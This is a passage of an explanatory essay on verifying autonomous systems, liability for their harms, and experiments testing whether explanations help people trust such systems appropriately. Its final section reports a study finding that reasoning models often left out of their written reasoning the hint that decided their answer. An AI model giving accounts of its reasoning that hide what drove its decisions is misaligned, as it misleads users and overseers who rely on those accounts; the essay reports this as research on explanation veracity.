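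Even with better formulas, the designer needs to know that the list of dangers is complete. At each step, Winikoff has the designer ask whether avoiding all the listed dangers would be enough to avoid the original one. A computer can't check this, because the statements are still in English and the answer depends on facts about the world. For example, Winikoff says that food, drink and medication aren't enough to keep someone healthy, since people also need exercise, company and a sense of meaning, but he leaves these out of the worked example. He might also have missed another need, and no proof about the program would reveal it.

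Winikoff calls the process an early sketch and doesn't know whether other designers could use it. The process also has no way to settle conflicts between tenets. For example, the robot is supposed to obey its owner, but the owner may tell it to stop reminding them to drink.

### Can a language model write the properties?

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, 58 written requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin, along with the code for each system. Claude turned each requirement into a property, and a model checker then tested the code against it.

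For 46 of the 58 requirements (79%), the model's property was logically equivalent to one that engineers had written by hand. The checker reached a correct verdict on 27 (46.5%), the same number as CoCoSim, a NASA tool that requires much more manual work. The checker ran out of time on most of the unsettled cases, so a better language model wouldn't have helped much with those. The automated method also found an arithmetic error that CoCoSim had missed, and avoided the engineers' mistake of connecting a property to the wrong value.

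Some of the disagreements are relevant to Winikoff's problem. In one case, the engineers had assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, but the requirements document didn't mention this and the model didn't add it. In another, the document poorly described how a system chooses between three conflicting signals, and the method could not detect the problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the experiment covered only the last step of Winikoff's process. Wang and colleagues started with specific requirements for programs of at most 251 lines, so they didn't test whether the model could work out what "do not harm" means for a care robot.

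### Starting from a human licence

Fisher and colleagues take the properties to check from the licences that people need to do the same work. The designer lists what the examiners test and finds a way to test the software for it. The tests may have to change, because a written exam can show that a pilot understands the rules, but software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. The software therefore has to be tested in realistic scenarios.

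The designer must also list what examiners take for granted in people. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and would notice if a wing came off. Licensing exams don't test for this, but an engineer can't assume that software can do the same. Software also may not interpret a rule sensibly. An air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding all the planes, so the specification has to state how much traffic the program should handle. The medication property in Winikoff's example needs a similar addition.

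This method gives the designer more guidance than a tenet does, because examiners and regulators have already worked out much of what the job requires. It helps less with jobs that no human does, and it doesn't make it easier to complete the list of things that everyone takes for granted.

Certification means that an independent body checks whether a system complies with the regulations. To make this easier, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers:

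- The reactions layer handles immediate control, as when an autopilot keeps a plane level.
- The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air.
- The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover, or in which it may be right to break them.

Suppose a drone is about to crash and can either come down in a populated area or cross a boundary it should normally stay within and come down on empty land. The rules layer would keep it inside the boundary, but the principles layer should let it cross. Engineers can use simulation and control theory to verify the reactions layer, and model checking to verify much of the other two. If a BDI agent makes the decisions, a checker can also examine why the agent broke a rule. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored needs a different remedy from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

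Someone still has to decide which rules a system may break. Fisher and colleagues leave it to philosophers to say what makes a decision good, and the law may not allow the exceptions an engineer would choose. They note that German law at the time didn't let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation.

### Who pays for the failures that remain

Winikoff suggested New Zealand's accident scheme as a model for recourse. Since 1974, it has compensated people for accidental injuries, regardless of who was at fault. Levies and taxes pay for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings. In return, injured people generally can't sue for compensation. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car wouldn't have to prove that the software was faulty, or find out whether the carmaker, a supplier or the owner was to blame.

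This would work well when autonomous systems cause physical injuries, but it wouldn't help someone whose loan application a program wrongly refused. Because manufacturers don't face the same threat of lawsuits, regulators would have to find other ways to make them careful, such as higher levies on dangerous products.

Winikoff also argues that autonomous systems must record enough for an auditor to find the cause of any harm. Claimants need these records much more when they have to go to court than under a no-fault scheme, but investigators would want them in either case to help prevent further accidents.

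For example, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Proving this can be very hard with complex software, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can contest these presumptions, which is easier with good records of what the system did and why.

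The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination or a purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

A person who has been refused a loan or lost a job because of a program's decision may first want to know the reason. In a 2021 article, Winikoff and the political scientist Julija Sardelić argued that the right to an explanation should be a human right. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives a narrower right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. An argument from rights doesn't depend on whether explanations increase trust, so it could hold even if Winikoff's 2017 claim that they do turned out to be wrong.

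Winikoff's claim that people need recourse before they can trust an autonomous system seems untested. No published experiment appears to compare how people judge the same system with and without a guarantee of compensation.

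## Do explanations make people trust a system when they should?

Researchers have run many more experiments on explanation than on recourse, and Winikoff has run several of those on explanation. His early ones tested which explanations people liked. He didn't publish a comparison of systems with and without explanations until 2026.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

For the first of the two surveys in *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read about the coffee scenario, learned what the agent had done and ranked five possible explanations for it. The agent's action differed between three groups of participants.

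Two explanations ranked above the rest. One combined a valuing with beliefs, such as that this was the best coffee available and the agent had no money. The other gave only a valuing, but a specific one, that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The vaguer claim that this was "the best possible coffee available" came last in two of the three groups. People liked it better in the third group, where the agent had gone to the shop, which did have the best coffee. Harbers's pattern of a goal and an enabling belief also ranked below the top two.

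Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) reported the second survey in more detail in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. The survey's 74 respondents, many of them students, imagined having a phone assistant called SAM that acts without being told to. In the scenario, the user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys them a bus ticket, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button.

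The longest explanation had four parts. First, SAM believed that there was no bicycle but enough money for a ticket. Second, it judged the bus better than walking because the bus was faster, and it thought speed mattered most to the user. Third, it had to buy the ticket so that the user could board, which Winikoff and Sidorenko call a link. Fourth, it wanted the user to be able to catch the bus. Each of the other four explanations left out some of these parts.

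Respondents rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, then ranked all five. The explanation with only beliefs and a valuing ranked first, and none of the others beat it on any of the three ratings. The explanations without a valuing ranked last. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including a link reduced the odds by more than two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have been reacting to its length.

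The scenario favours valuings, because a user without a bicycle could still have walked. Only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus.

Neither survey shows that explanations increase trust. The second included a question about whether people trusted SAM "because it can provide me a relevant explanation", but that wording assumes that explanations are a reason for trust. The answers had a correlation of 0.46 with people's trust in technology generally, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Winikoff and Sidorenko found this encouraging, since a very strong correlation would have suggested that explanations had little effect on trust. But other factors could also have kept the correlation from being stronger, such as how useful people expected SAM to be.

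### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff tested how explanations affect trust in his 2026 paper on contrastive explanations. He recruited participants through the website Prolific and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about each of two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue.

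In one scenario, the robot has put its ingredients in a bowl but has no mixer, so it mixes them by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and doesn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentions only the missing mixer. Software worked out the reasons from a goal tree, and a person put them into English.

After each scenario, participants said whether the system had done what it should. After three scenarios with the same system, they filled in a longer questionnaire that measured their trust in it on a scale from 1 to 5.

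Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, or about 35 in each group. He removed 30 people who had failed at least one attention check, such as a statement that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. He removed another 27, a fifth of those who had passed the checks, because their short answers about trust didn't match their answers to the longer questionnaire. This is a little worrying because trust was what he was measuring.

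The median trust scores were as follows.

| System | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

In one passage Winikoff swaps the two figures for full explanations, but they are the lowest in either order.

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Trust with either kind of explanation didn't differ significantly from trust with none. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

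Winikoff did find a significant difference in how confident people were that the system had acted correctly. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident than people who had read none, even though the system's action was plainly sensible. In one, a robot flips a half-cooked pancake with a spatula, and in the other, a drone with a low battery heads for a charging station. He suspects that explanations that are too long or complex make people less sure.

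These two results also call for some caution, because Winikoff adjusted for multiple comparisons but doesn't say whether the adjustment covered all six scenarios or only the three groups within each one. The p-values, which measure how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if explanations had no effect, were 0.010 and 0.012. If the adjustment covered only the groups, a strict correction for six scenarios would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither result would pass.

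At the end of the survey, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive one in two of the pancake scenarios and had no clear preference in two of the drone scenarios. They preferred the full explanation in the spatula and battery scenarios, even though full explanations had been associated with lower confidence there.

Contrastive explanations were shorter in Winikoff's computational test, but they can omit the reason people want, which is probably why people disliked them in those two cases. The robot's only explanation for flipping the pancake was that it had a spatula, with no mention of the first side being ready. Winikoff points out that this explanation contrasted flipping the pancake with tossing it, an alternative readers may not have had in mind. The drone's explanation for moving towards the charging station instead of charging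 was that it wasn't at the station. This is true, but most people would rather hear that the battery was low.

In the last two drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies to a first responder, but its full explanation mentions a task to guide the responder. The contrastive explanations don't mention that task. This apparent mistake may have made people who read the full explanations trust the drone less, in which case the length of those explanations wasn't the only cause.

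### Are explanations necessary, then?

These results are evidence against the idea that explaining a good system's actions reliably makes people trust it more. They are much weaker evidence against Winikoff's 2017 claim, which was about appropriate trust. Both systems in the study behaved sensibly throughout, so he couldn't measure whether explanations help people distrust a system that doesn't deserve trust.

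An experiment that tested the claim would need a good system and a bad one, each with and without explanations. If explanations work as Winikoff hoped, they should widen the gap between people's trust in the good system and their trust in the bad one. Average trust could stay the same or fall.

The scenarios also didn't fit Winikoff's original argument well, because it was about correct behaviour that looks wrong, like the rescuer's odd assignment. When a robot takes ingredients out of the cupboard to make pancakes, the reason is obvious without an explanation. SAM's unexpected bus ticket would have been a better test, but everyone in that survey saw explanations. With only about 35 people in each group, a small benefit from explanations could also have gone unnoticed.

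People who got no explanations gave the systems scores slightly above the middle of the scale, about the same as everyone else. Winikoff's claim therefore depends on explanations leading to "appropriate" trust, and he has not yet tested whether they do.

Explanations also had an unwelcome effect in an earlier experiment, where children followed a virtual robot's suggestions less often when it explained them. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) studied children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a health app featuring the robot for about three months. The robot suggested tasks, such as playing a quiz or watching a video about diabetes. At different times, it gave each child explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations that appealed to emotions, or no explanation.

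Winikoff reports that Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations told children things they already knew. A child who learns that a video is meant to teach something familiar has a good reason to skip it. If they were right, the explanations helped children make better decisions but looked like a failure, because the researchers counted how often children followed the robot's suggestions.

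### Trusting a system too much

In some situations people trust a machine far more than they should. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot during the staged fire, although half had just seen it guide badly. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) quotes Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, as saying that it might now be more important to find out how to stop people trusting such robots too much.

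The robot didn't explain itself, so the experiment supports Winikoff's view that without explanations, people can easily trust a machine when they shouldn't. But it can't show that an explanation would have helped, and people in a smoke-filled corridor may have no time to read one. The participants also ignored evidence that the robot performed poorly, which is a problem for anyone who would base trust on performance instead. The emergency seems to have mattered, since CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in non-emergency simulations. The researchers thought participants saw the robot as an authority figure.

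Explanations can even add to the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, calls the field's assumption that explanations calibrate trust false. It cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of help that they liked and trusted least. This is a reason not to rely on preference surveys like the two about coffee and SAM. The review recommends making people check the AI's recommendations, for instance by asking them why one might be wrong.

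Other recent results suggest that some kinds of explanation help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It also cites earlier work in which the explanations that helped people most were those that showed where the AI might fail.

But people have to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant who didn't trust the AI said they "had to check what it claimed". The correlations are weak and don't show which came first, but they suggest that people who trust a system more may be less likely to discover when it is wrong.

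Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about a system's limitations affects their trust in it. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the assessment. Participants received different introductions to the system, and one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same.

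Ventura and colleagues then compared people's trust with how well the system had performed on the cases they saw. Only the introduction about limitations reliably affected how closely the two matched, and only in ratings of individual cases. People's trust did not become steadily better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw affected the match much more than the introduction did. This could happen if people gave similar ratings however well the system did, so that their trust was about right for some sets and wrong for others.

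Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether having them is better than having none. The skin-lesion and fact-checking systems only give advice, and there is less evidence about systems that act by themselves.

### When the explanation is false

An explanation can only help people trust appropriately if it is true. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) made this one of the first things to check about a system. Their scoresheet is a one-page form for comparing systems or specifying what a new one must be able to explain, and it doesn't produce a score.

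On the form, the assessor first records whether outsiders can see the source code and any training data, and whether they can talk to the developers and to independent experts they trust. The form then covers veracity, which is how closely explanations match the reasoning that produced the behaviour. The assessor rates veracity as low or high and records what the developers have done to ensure it. The next item is general explanations of how the system works and how well, including its limitations.

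The longest part of the form covers explanations of particular decisions. The assessor records whether users can ask follow-up questions, whether explanations indicate how confident the system was, and whether they use concepts such as goals, beliefs or values. The form also lists the types of question the system can answer, from "did you do X?" and "why?" to "what would you have done if …?". The assessor also records whether the software produces the answers itself or leaves some of the work to a person.

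Winikoff and colleagues include veracity because an invented explanation can mislead people and so be worse than none. If people take any explanation as a sign that the system is competent, as the experiment in *Beyond Explainable AI* suggests, a false explanation could make them trust a bad system more.

The most direct way to get high veracity is to produce explanations from the part of the system that makes the decisions, or from a log like the one TriQPAN keeps. If the explanations come from a separate model, as with policy graphs, the developers have to check that the model matches the system. For example, they can change a supposed reason and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

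Even the direct approach needs checking. The explanations in Winikoff's 2026 experiment came from a goal tree, but two of them apparently attributed the wrong task to the drone. The error could have been in the tree or in the English version, and a "high" rating for the method wouldn't have revealed it.

Veracity is a much bigger problem for agents that run on language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested its accuracy by changing a possible reason for an answer, much as the scoresheet paper recommends. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the hint made a model switch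 to that answer, a truthful account of its reasoning would include the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that included it, so the models weren't simply being brief. A user who read the reasoning would usually have had no way to tell that the hint had decided the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be different for newer ones.

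These models' explanations would have to be rated "low" for veracity on the scoresheet. The software around a language model can still log every message it sends and every file it changes, which would let an investigator reliably establish what the agent did, but not why.
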